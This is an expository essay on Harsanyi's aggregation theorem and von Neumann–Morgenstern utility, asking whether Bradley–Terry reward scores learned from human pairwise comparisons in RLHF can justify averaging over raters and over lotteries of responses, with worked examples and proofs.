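# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and rewards learned from human comparisons

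## Utilities, lotteries and rewards learned from comparisons

John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It is a result in welfare economics, which studies how to judge whether a group of people is better or worse off. Roughly, if individuals and the group all choose consistently under risk, and the group respects whatever the individuals agree on, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Economists and philosophers have long cited the theorem as an argument for adding people's utilities together.

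More recently, Harsanyi's theorem has appeared in research on AI language models, whose developers also have to turn many people's preferences into one number. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the model to favour the kind of response people tend to pick. If the theorem covers this procedure, then averaging over people has a justification from first principles. Whether it does depends on what sort of number a utility is and what sort the training produces.

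### Rankings and lotteries

A rater (a person whose comparisons serve as training data) might rank three responses to the same prompt, with A best, B second and C worst. Any three numbers that decrease from A to C record this ranking, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. Economists call such numbers an ordinal utility. Only their order has meaning, so the gap of 98 between A and B in the second example is meaningless.

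With a cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful too, as they are with temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but on both scales the rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used choices under risk to give meaning to the gaps between utilities. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. "A with probability 0.5, C with probability 0.5" is a lottery, and so is "B for certain", which puts all the probability on one outcome. A prize can itself be a lottery, and we then multiply the probabilities. For example, a coin flip between B and a second coin flip between A and C gives 50% B, 25% A and 25% C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated these probabilities as objective chances (Stanford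 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*), so everyone who looks at a lottery sees the same odds.

The ranking of A, B and C doesn't determine whether the rater prefers B for certain or the coin flip between A and C. Two raters with the same ranking can choose differently, and no number of questions about which response is better would reveal this difference.

### The four axioms

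Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) put four conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between M for certain and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. This excludes outcomes so bad that a person would refuse any chance of them, however small.
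- Independence: a person who prefers L to M still prefers L to M after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery N.

Independence is the axiom the result depends on most, and the one most often criticized. Suppose the rater prefers B for certain to the coin flip between A and C. Now suppose another coin is tossed first. If it lands tails, the rater gets C regardless. If it lands heads, the rater gets whichever they chose, B or the original flip. The choice is now between "50% B, 50% C" and "25% A, 75% C", and independence requires the rater to prefer the option that contains B. The argument is that tails brings C on either choice, so only heads can matter, and on heads the rater faces the same choice as before.

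People do not always choose this way. Some take the certain middle option but switch to the long shot once both options are risky. The paradox named after the economist Maurice Allais is based on such choices. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, calls Allais the most prominent critic of the expected utility model. Defenders of the axioms usually reply that the axioms are a standard for consistent choice, not a description of behaviour.

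### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a number u for each outcome such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

the person likes L at least as much as M if and only if E[u] under L ≥ E[u] under M,

where E[u] is the expected value: multiply the number for each outcome by its probability and add up. That number is the person's VNM utility.

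The proof constructs the utilities by giving A the value 1 and C the value 0. Continuity guarantees a probability at which the rater is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with that probability and C otherwise. That probability, say 0.7, is the value of B. In a more complicated lottery, independence lets us replace each outcome with the gamble between A and C that the rater finds just as good. Multiplying the probabilities through reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting A instead of C, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility. For this rater, the coin flip between A and C is worth 0.5, so the rater takes B. After the extra coin toss, the option with B is worth 0.35 and the other is worth 0.25, so the rater still prefers the option with B.

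The choice of 1 and 0 for the endpoints was arbitrary. Multiply every utility by a positive number a and add a constant b, and the expected value of each lottery changes in the same way:

E[a·u + b] = a·E[u] + b.

The order of the lotteries does not change. With a = 100 and b = −20, for example, A, B and C have the values 80, 50 and −20. The coin flip is now worth 30, which is less than B, so the rater still chooses B.

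Other changes make the numbers wrong, even when they keep the ranking of the three responses. Squaring the original values gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps A above B and B above C but puts the coin flip, at 0.5, above B, contrary to the rater's preference. A VNM utility is therefore cardinal, meaning that its zero and unit are conventions but the ratio of one gap to another is a fact about the person. Because each person's zero and unit are conventions, the theorem gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's.

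### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training a language model on human comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three basic steps: developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Developers now use RLHF alongside other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. According to Lambert, the human comparisons mostly shape style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

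To collect comparisons, developers show a rater a prompt with two responses, and the rater picks one. Some developers ask for more, such as a ranking of several responses or a score from 1 to 5 for each. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) reports that developers often reduce even these answers to pairs, with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response.

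To get from pairs to numbers, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks one item over another is that item's share of the two strengths combined. If one writes the strength of a response as exp(r), the probability becomes

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

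The number r is the Bradley–Terry score. The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores, so equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing either one. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that raters choose A over B 88% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time.

The scores come from the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers commonly build it by adding one small output layer to a language model. They fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible under the formula. In practice this amounts to minimizing the average, over all the pairs in the data, of

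loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below. Pairs that the network ranks wrongly therefore have the largest effect on its parameters.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, even if the constant differs between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the reason to judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and how it behaves in use, and not to treat its raw score as an absolute utility.

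In the last step the scores become a training target. A language model does not give one fixed answer to a prompt; it samples from a probability distribution over responses. Seen as a rule that assigns such a distribution to each prompt, the model is called a policy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes the standard objective as an expected score minus a penalty. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

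E[r(y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response sampled from π, and π₀ is the model as it stood before this step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over responses sampled from π, of the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). It is zero if the policy has not moved and grows as the policy departs from its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. Without it, the policy can drift into responses that score very well and read very badly.

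The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ).

If the starting model produces A, B and C a third of the time each, the scores stay at 3, 1 and 0, and λ is 1, the best policy produces A about 84% of the time, B 11% and C 4%. The average score rises from 1.33 to 2.65. With λ at 2, the penalty is stronger and the shares are 63%, 23% and 14%. How often a user sees the worst response therefore depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on their order. When the penalty is weak, even a small gap can move a lot of probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes from this that minor-looking errors in combining raters' preferences can grow large by the end of training.

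Many developers now use direct preference optimization, which fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution expresses each score in terms of the policy's own probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt that drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The method therefore still fits scores implicitly and still averages in the same way.

### Two averages that call for VNM utilities

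A policy is a lottery over responses, and apart from the penalty, the last step of training ranks these lotteries by their average score. This is legitimate if the scores are VNM utilities, because those are constructed so that their averages follow the person's preferences, but it may not be legitimate for other scores.

A, B and C can be placed on three different numerical scales. A VNM utility reflects the rater's choices between lotteries. Differences in strength-of-preference utility measure how much more the rater likes one response than another, without reference to risk. A Bradley–Terry score reflects how often raters choose one response over another. A is highest and C lowest on all three scales, but B's position between them can differ. With the figures above, B is 70% of the way from C to A in VNM utility and a third of the way in Bradley–Terry score. The coin flip between A and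 C therefore has a higher average Bradley–Terry score than B (1.5 against 1) but a lower expected VNM utility for the rater (0.5 against 0.7). Comparisons between single responses cannot reveal this conflict, because none of them involves a lottery.

Economists have worried about confusing such scales since the 1950s. Quiggin recalls that Leonard Savage, who extended the VNM theory to subjective probabilities, warned against confusing VNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations." The two are easy to confuse because the raw data can look identical. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) lists pairwise comparisons as the usual source for language-model rewards, ordinal utilities in recommendation systems and cardinal utilities in financial decisions. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025),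 RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula to infer cardinal values from ordinal answers, and is unlikely to get them right. Lambert and colleagues accept that the VNM theorem "in theory" lets designers build a reward function, but point out that it assumes a lot about raters, whose preferences drift over time, may not be transitive, and can depend on how a screen displays the options.

The other average is over people, and Harsanyi's theorem, which is supposed to justify it, also takes VNM utilities as input. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi to justify the population's average utility as what a reward model should learn, and their training objective averages over both users and random outputs. They concede in a footnote that their utilities are defined over sure outcomes, while the theorem's are defined over lotteries. The question for both averages is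 whether numbers fitted to choices between sure responses can serve as VNM utilities.

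## What Harsanyi's theorem assumes and proves

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a finite list of outcomes, a group of people, and a collective preference. The collective preference is a single ranking of all the lotteries over those outcomes, and it stands for the group as a whole. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, took this ranking to be one person's judgement about what is good for society, so it need not come from a vote. As in the VNM theorem, the probabilities in each lottery are the same for everyone.

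The theorem has three premises:

1. Individual expected utility: each person's preferences satisfy the four VNM axioms, so the n people have VNM utilities u₁, …, uₙ.
2. Collective expected utility: the collective preference satisfies the same axioms, so it has a VNM utility u₀.
3. Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective is indifferent too.

It follows that there are numbers c₀, c₁, …, cₙ such that, for every outcome x,

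u₀(x) = c₀ + c₁·u₁(x) + … + cₙ·uₙ(x).

The multipliers c₁ to cₙ are the weights. The constant c₀ never affects a choice. The theorem proves that weights exist, but it doesn't determine how large they should be or whether the sum measures anyone's welfare.

Harsanyi later called his philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". Mongin and Pivato (2018) quote this remark in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. They agree that economists rely on expected utility and the Pareto principle all the time, but they find Harsanyi's use of them controversial.

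### Two raters and four responses

Suppose two raters, Ruth and Sam, have the following VNM utilities for four responses. Ruth has the same utilities for A, B and C as the rater in the earlier example.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (u₁) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sam (u₂) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The smaller of the two | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The example needs a fourth response. A lottery over A, B and C has two free probabilities, because the third is whatever remains, and Ruth's and Sam's expected utilities together determine both. Ruth and Sam are therefore never both indifferent between two different lotteries, and Pareto indifference rules nothing out. Adding D leaves one probability free, so both raters can be indifferent between different lotteries.

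Now compare a coin flip between A and C with a coin flip between B and D. Each is worth 0.5 to Ruth and 0.5 to Sam, so Pareto indifference requires the collective to be indifferent as well. Since the collective maximizes expected utility, this means that

u₀(A) + u₀(C) = u₀(B) + u₀(D).

Someone who cares about equality might break this rule by giving each response the utility of whichever rater likes it less, as in the last row of the table, and ranking lotteries by the expected value of that utility. The flip between A and C is then worth 0 and the flip between B and D is worth 0.45, so the collective prefers the second flip although neither rater does.

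A utility satisfies the equation exactly when it is a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ plus a constant. A utility for four responses consists of four numbers. The equation leaves three of them free, and the constant and the two weights can adjust all three.

### The proof

The general proof uses the same idea. The version here follows *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023), which adapts a 1992 proof by the economist Peter Hammond.

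We can write each utility as a list of numbers, one per outcome, and each lottery as a list of probabilities in the same order. Expected utility is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is therefore linear in the probabilities, so a given shift of probability changes a person's expected utility by the same amount whatever the starting lottery.

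Suppose that u₀ is not a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. The lists that can be written as such sums form a flat space (a line, a plane, or the equivalent in more dimensions), and u₀ lies outside it. Drop a perpendicular from u₀ to this space and call it w. It has three properties:

- It is perpendicular to the list 1, 1, …, 1, so its entries add up to zero. Adding a small multiple of w to a lottery moves probability between outcomes and keeps the total at 1.
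- It is perpendicular to every uᵢ, so this shift changes nobody's expected utility.
- Its dot product with u₀ equals its own squared length, which is positive, so the shift raises the collective's expected utility.

We can shift the lottery that gives every outcome the same probability by a multiple of w small enough to keep all probabilities positive. Every person is indifferent between the two lotteries, but the collective prefers the shifted one. This contradicts Pareto indifference, so u₀ must be a weighted sum.

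For the equality-minded collective above, w is −0.225, 0.225, −0.225, 0.225. Adding w to the lottery that gives each response a 25% chance yields 2.5% for A, 47.5% for B, 2.5% for C and 47.5% for D. Ruth's and Sam's expected utilities stay at 0.5, while the collective's rises from 0.225 to 0.4275.

It may still seem odd that an assumption about lotteries produces addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, make the step intuitive. Suppose two people each care only about whether they themselves receive some benefit. With one coin flip, heads benefits both and tails benefits neither. With another, heads benefits only the first person and tails only the second. Each person has a 50% chance either way, so both are indifferent, and the collective must be too. If we set the collective value of benefiting neither at 0, then

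½·V(both) = ½·V(first only) + ½·V(second only),

and doubling both sides shows that the collective value of benefiting both is the sum of the separate values. The Pareto condition makes the collective ignore whether the two people win together or at each other's expense, and expected utility converts this into addition.

### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference allows a collective to prefer the opposite of what everyone in it prefers. Hänni points out that minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies the condition, because the collective is still indifferent whenever everyone is. With u₀ = −u₁ − u₂, the collective prefers D to B, although Ruth and Sam both prefer B. Harsanyi noted in 1955 that formally ruling out negative weights requires one more postulate.

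| Pareto condition | Weights |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference: the collective is indifferent whenever everyone is | Positive, negative or zero |
| Semistrong Pareto: the collective likes L at least as much as M whenever everyone does | Can all be non-negative |
| Strong Pareto: in addition, it prefers L to M if at least one person prefers L and nobody prefers M | Can all be positive |

The table reads "can be" because several sets of weights may describe the same collective. If Ruth and Sam had identical utilities, for example, weights of 3 and −1 would produce the same ranking as weights of 1 and 1.

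For semistrong Pareto, Hänni uses the cone formed by all sums of the individuals' utilities with non-negative weights, plus a constant. If u₀ lies outside the cone, a flat surface separates it from the cone. Shifting probability in the direction perpendicular to that surface can then lower the collective's expected utility without lowering any individual's, which semistrong Pareto forbids.

In the example, strong Pareto makes both weights positive. Sam is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with 40% A and 60% C, since both are worth 0.6 to him, but Ruth prefers B by 0.7 to 0.4. The difference in collective utility is therefore 0.3·c₁, and strong Pareto requires the collective to prefer B, so Ruth's weight c₁ is positive. Sam's weight is positive by the same argument, because Ruth is indifferent between B and a lottery with 70% A and 30% C, while Sam prefers B.

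A requirement that applies only to strict preferences also suffices in most cases. The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses how a future AI might combine people's preferences. (CEV, coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI act on what humanity would want after reflection.) It assumes that the collective prefers L to M whenever every person does, and that there is at least one pair of options, B and D, for which everyone prefers B to D. Suppose everyone is indifferent between L and M. If a small chance of B is mixed into L and the same chance of D into M, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the collective does too. As the chance shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the collective likes L at least as much as M. Mixing B into M and D into L gives the reverse, so the collective is indifferent. The same argument shows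 that the collective likes L at least as much as M when some people prefer L and the rest are indifferent, which makes this condition strong enough for non-negative weights.

Harsanyi's original proof relied on pairs of lotteries like those that fixed the signs of Ruth's and Sam's weights. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin explain that he tacitly assumed "Independent Prospects", which means that for each person there is a pair of lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. This assumption fails whenever two people have identical or exactly opposed preferences. Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 proved that the theorem doesn't need it, and the perpendicular argument above doesn't use it either. Independent Prospects does make the weights unique once everyone's utility scale is fixed, for which d'Aspremont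 and Mongin cite Coulhon and Mongin, as well as Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*. For the result on positive weights, they cite Domotor, John Weymark, and a 1995 paper by De Meyer and Mongin.

All these versions take one set of individual preferences as given. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a counterpart for a rule that must work for every possible set of VNM utilities. This counterpart also requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on people's utilities for those two. The three Pareto conditions again yield weights of any sign, non-negative weights and positive weights, respectively.

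### Without the Pareto condition

Without the Pareto condition, the collective can have any VNM utility. It could favour long responses that nobody likes. More plausibly, it could maximize the expected utility of whichever rater is worse off with each response, like the equality-minded collective above. A flip between A and C always leaves one rater with nothing, whereas a flip between B and D never does. Ruth's and Sam's own expected utilities do not reflect this difference.

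Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list philosophers and economists who accept the Pareto principle for sure outcomes but reject it for lotteries. On this view, the collective sometimes prefers an option that is worse for everyone. In the example, it prefers D for certain (worth 0.3) to the flip between A and C (worth 0), although the flip is better for both Ruth (0.5 against 0.3) and Sam (0.5 against 0.4). The LessWrong post gives this as the reason not to add a separate term for equality to an AI's utility function. An egalitarian can answer that both raters prefer the flip only because neither knows yet who will lose, and that one of them certainly will.

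A collective might also respect unanimity with only small exceptions. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, extends the theorem to this case. Under his weakened condition, whenever everyone likes L at least as much as M, the collective's expected utility for L may fall below that for M by at most a tolerance ε. He proves that this holds if and only if some weighted sum of individual utilities with non-negative weights, plus a constant, stays within ε/2 of the collective's utility for every lottery. A matching result for indifference allows weights of any sign. When the list of outcomes is finite, the bound is exact, so the distance to the nearest such sum with non-negative weights is half the largest violation.

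For the equality-minded collective, the largest violation is the 0.45 difference between the two coin flips. No weighted sum comes closer to its utilities than 0.5·u₁ + 0.5·u₂ − 0.275, which gives 0.225, 0.375, 0.225 and 0.075 for the four responses, each off by 0.225. This is a poor approximation, because the collective's utilities only run from 0 to 0.6. If the collective instead puts 90% of its weight on the raters' average utility and 10% on the smaller of their two utilities, the largest violation falls to 0.045, and an equally weighted sum comes within 0.0225 of the collective's utilities, which now run from 0.345 to 0.645.

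The tolerance therefore has to be small relative to the range of the collective's utility. Once it reaches the full range, every collective satisfies the condition, including one that ignores people altogether. Nascimento gives an example with two people and three outcomes. The people have opposite preferences about the first outcome, and both are indifferent between the other two. If the collective assigns the outcomes utilities of 0, 0 and 1, no weighted sum of the people's utilities approximates them better than a constant does. If it assigns 0, 0.9 and 1, a weighted sum comes within 0.05. Nascimento also shows that the natural approximate version of strong Pareto doesn't guarantee positive weights, so he strengthens it. His result relaxes only the Pareto condition, and the people and the collective must still satisfy the VNM axioms exactly.

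### Without individual expected utility

Harsanyi knew that people's choices do not always fit the axioms. He wrote in a 1955 note that we can then use the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, with perfect information and careful reasoning. Without this or a similar substitution, people whose choices violate the axioms have no VNM utilities to add.

The equality-minded collective can then satisfy Pareto indifference. Suppose Ruth values each lottery at

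E[min(u₁, u₂)] + max(0, E[u₁] − E[u₂]),

where min picks the smaller of the two numbers in the table and max the larger of two quantities. Sam uses the same formula with u₁ and u₂ exchanged. Both still value the four sure responses as in the table. For the flip between A and C, however, the formula gives 0 for each of them, and for the flip between B and D it gives 0.45. Both now prefer the second flip, as the collective does. In fact, for every lottery the smaller of their two valuations equals E[min(u₁, u₂)], which is what the collective maximizes, so it never opposes a preference they share.

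These preferences violate independence because Ruth prefers A to C but finds a coin flip between them no better than C for certain. Few people would choose this way, and the example only shows that the theorem needs its first premise. Dropping that premise doesn't always allow a new rule. If all raters made the choices in the Allais paradox, strong Pareto would require the collective to make the same choices and so violate independence too.

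### Without collective expected utility

If the collective need not maximize expected utility, it can rank lotteries by the product E[u₁]·E[u₂]. This rule satisfies strong Pareto for Ruth and Sam. It assigns 0 to A and C, because each gives one rater zero utility, and 0.25 to the coin flip between them. A weighted sum cannot produce this ranking, because its value for the flip is midway between its values for A and C and so cannot exceed both. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum of the logarithms of expected utilities, but the theorem's conclusion is about a sum of the utilities themselves.

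Rules of this kind are common in bargaining theory. In the Nash solution, the parties choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains over having no deal. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that neither solution can be the favourite option of a collective that satisfies the VNM axioms. They also cite Yves Sprumont, who dropped the axioms for the collective and derived a "relative egalitarian" rule. This rule puts everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives priority to whoever has the lowest expected utility.

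### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that the collective should sometimes prefer a coin flip between two outcomes to either outcome for certain. Suppose Ruth and Sam have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided. Giving it to Ruth and giving it to Sam seem equally good, but tossing a coin seems fairer than either because it gives both a chance.

Independence rules out this preference. If the collective is indifferent between A and C, it must remain indifferent after we mix each half and half with A. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing C with A gives the coin flip, so the coin flip is no better than awarding the good to Ruth outright.

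Diamond is concerned with equality of chances, while the collective that looks at the smaller utility is concerned with equality of results. Mongin and Pivato describe a long-running conflict between these two kinds of egalitarianism. In the example, the flip between A and C makes chances equal but leaves results as unequal as A does. The collective expected utility premise excludes concern for equal chances, and the Pareto condition excludes concern for equal results.

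Harsanyi replied in 1975 that welfare economists do not have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from his paper's subtitle. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978) he counted the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, among the "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions". According to this principle, whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. On this reasoning, it is hard to see what the coin toss could add in Diamond's case. Whichever way the coin lands, one person gets the good and the other does not, and the collective regards those two results as equally good.

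This argument is more convincing for one person than for a group. When Ruth chooses for herself, nobody loses anything because of the outcome that did not happen. But if a group tosses a coin and awards the good to Ruth, the other outcome was Sam's chance of getting it. The principle assumes that this chance has no value of its own once the coin has landed. Diamond denies that assumption, so calling the principle compelling does not answer his objection.

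His position also has a difficulty. Suppose the coin lands in Ruth's favour. If a toss is better than an outright award, the collective should toss again, and the same reasoning applies after every toss, so it will never hand over the good. The natural response is that Sam has already had his chance, so giving Ruth the good after a fair toss differs from giving it to her without one. But then these are different outcomes and should be listed separately. A fair toss is then no longer a mixture of the two outright awards, and the collective can prefer it without violating any assumption.

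Agents can prefer the lottery for reasons other than fairness. A commenter under the LessWrong post imagines one agent who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another who wants staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would accept an AI that tosses a fair coin to choose between the two goals, but if the AI pursued one goal for certain, the other agent would reject it. Another participant mentioned a proposal to let the AI's utility function depend on the toss, so that the AI satisfies the axioms afterwards. The objection was that the joint preference for the toss still violates them, because the toss settles the goal before the AI has any utility function.

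Listing fair and unfair awards as separate outcomes makes a preference for fair awards consistent with the theorem's premises only if people themselves care about the difference. If Sam would rather lose a fair toss than be passed over, his utilities reflect this and the weighted sum includes it. The sum also includes the practical benefits of a toss, such as preventing favouritism, to the extent that they affect people. But if only the collective cares how the good is awarded, Ruth and Sam are both indifferent between A after a toss and A without one, while the collective is not, so it violates Pareto indifference. A collective that values fair chances for their own sake therefore has to reject either its own expected utility premise or the Pareto condition, depending on how we describe the outcomes.

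## What a Bradley–Terry score measures

Harsanyi's first premise is that each person has a VNM utility. Applying the theorem to learned rewards also requires measuring those utilities, and training produces a Bradley–Terry score as the measure. That score can misrepresent a rater's VNM utility even when the rater satisfies all four VNM axioms.

The size of a score gap depends on raters' errors and disagreements. If raters chose response A over response B every time, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, so the best-fitting gap would be infinite, whether they thought A slightly better or vastly better. The gap is finite only because raters sometimes choose B, and its meaning depends on why they do.

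### From noise to the formula

Economists derive the formula from a random utility model. Each response has a fixed value v. Whenever a rater compares two responses, the model adds a random error to each value, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. The errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale s, so an error is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x/s)). The distribution is roughly bell-shaped, with a longer tail on the right.

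Write d for v(A) − v(B). The derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose the error for A is x. The rater picks A if the error for B is below x + d, which happens with probability exp(−exp(−(x + d)/s)). If we write t for exp(−x/s), this becomes exp(−t·exp(−d/s)).
2. The error for A is itself random. It follows from the definition of the Gumbel distribution that t has the density exp(−t) on the positive numbers.
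3. Averaging over t gives the overall probability:

P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·exp(−d/s))·exp(−t) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)) = σ(d/s).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = v/s. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states the same result as three conditions on the difference between the two shifted values: it follows a logistic distribution, as the difference between two such Gumbel draws does; its mean is the difference between the underlying scores; and its scale is 1. The last condition only sets the unit for the scores.

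The derivation does not require v to be a VNM utility. v could equally be a strength-of-preference utility or a quick impression of how polished a response looks.

### Where the noise comes from

Suppose raters choose A over B 88% of the time, perhaps because each rater wavers. A rater who picks A with probability 0.88 on every occasion would, if asked twice, give the same answer both times only 79% of the time. Developers usually assume that such answers scatter around a fixed preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the alternative that the rater's state shifts during the work, in which case there may be no single v for the answers to scatter around.

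Alternatively, raters may have steady preferences but misperceive the responses. They may skim, miss a factual error, or mistake a confident tone for knowledge. The 88% then depends partly on how easy the difference between A and B is to notice.

It is also possible that nobody wavers or misreads anything, and raters simply differ. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, spell out this interpretation. Each rater always gives the same answer to the same question, based on a value that all raters share plus a personal bias. Chance enters only through which rater happens to get the question. If the differences between biases follow a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. On this reading 88% of raters prefer A and 12% prefer B, and the score gap of 2 does not reveal how strongly any of them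 feels. (Pooling raters also affects whose preferences count for how much, which matters for the weights in Harsanyi's sum.)

The data don't record why raters made their choices, so the 88% is compatible with all three explanations and any mixture of them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of rater. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

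### What the choices identify

With unlimited comparisons of every pair, developers would know the log-odds of each choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the best possible scoring function has score differences equal to these log-odds. The log-odds equal differences in an underlying reward only if the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how the raters choose.

One part of the formula can be tested. Because score differences add up, the log-odds that A beats C must equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 imply that A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 98% of the time. If A beat C only 70% of the time and the other two rates stayed at 88%, no set of scores could fit all three rates.

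Even a perfect fit determines only the ratio v/s, so it cannot separate a large difference in value from a small amount of noise. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) analyses an experiment that shows this. Twenty-five people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, over 31,854 trials. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences are known. For the same one-step difference, the fitted log-odds were 0.45 for the least sensitive participant, who would pick the right bar 61% of the time, and 2.70 for the most sensitive, who would pick it 94% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person separately would make the gap six times larger for the most sensitive participant, although both looked at the same bars.

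For one rater, an unknown scale is harmless, because a VNM utility has no fixed unit either. The assumed shape of the noise is a bigger problem. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed a model with normally distributed errors. If the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 1, values of 2.36, 1.18 and 0 for A, B and C make A beat B and B beat C 88% of the time, just as Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 do. The models disagree only about how often A beats C, which is 99.1% in Thurstone's model and 98.2% in Bradley–Terry. Telling them apart would take roughly a thousand comparisons of A with C. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) notes that rescaling brings the two models close together and expects the choice between them not to affect its results.

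In both models B is halfway between A and C, but less familiar noise distributions can put it almost anywhere. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) write in *Time will tell* that preferences cannot be inferred from noisy choices without assumptions about the noise. They show that response times can replace those assumptions under a simple condition, and the experiment with the bars suggests why. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing calculates that a single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained a small but measurable amount. Annotation platforms could record response times too, but these would still be for choices between sure responses, so they would not show how a rater weighs a chance of C.

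### The same choices with a different utility

Take a rater whose choices fit scores of 4, 2 and 0 perfectly. Suppose that when she reads a response she forms an impression q of its quality. The true qualities are 4, 2 and 0, and a Gumbel error with scale 1 shifts each impression. Her VNM utility for a response of quality q is

u(q) = (81/80)·(1 − 3^(−q)).

This function rises steeply at first and then flattens. It gives A a utility of 1, B 0.9 and C 0. Because u always increases with q, she assigns a higher utility to the response that impresses her more. She therefore chooses by her impressions, and the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of 4, 2 and 0 predicts her choice probabilities exactly.

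Now offer her B for certain or a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C.

| | A | B | C | 60% A, 40% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| VNM utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

The lottery has a higher average score than B, but the rater prefers B by a wide margin. A lottery's average score is higher than B's whenever the chance of A exceeds 50%, but she would accept the lottery over B only if that chance exceeded 90%. Ranking by average score is therefore wrong for every lottery between those two thresholds.

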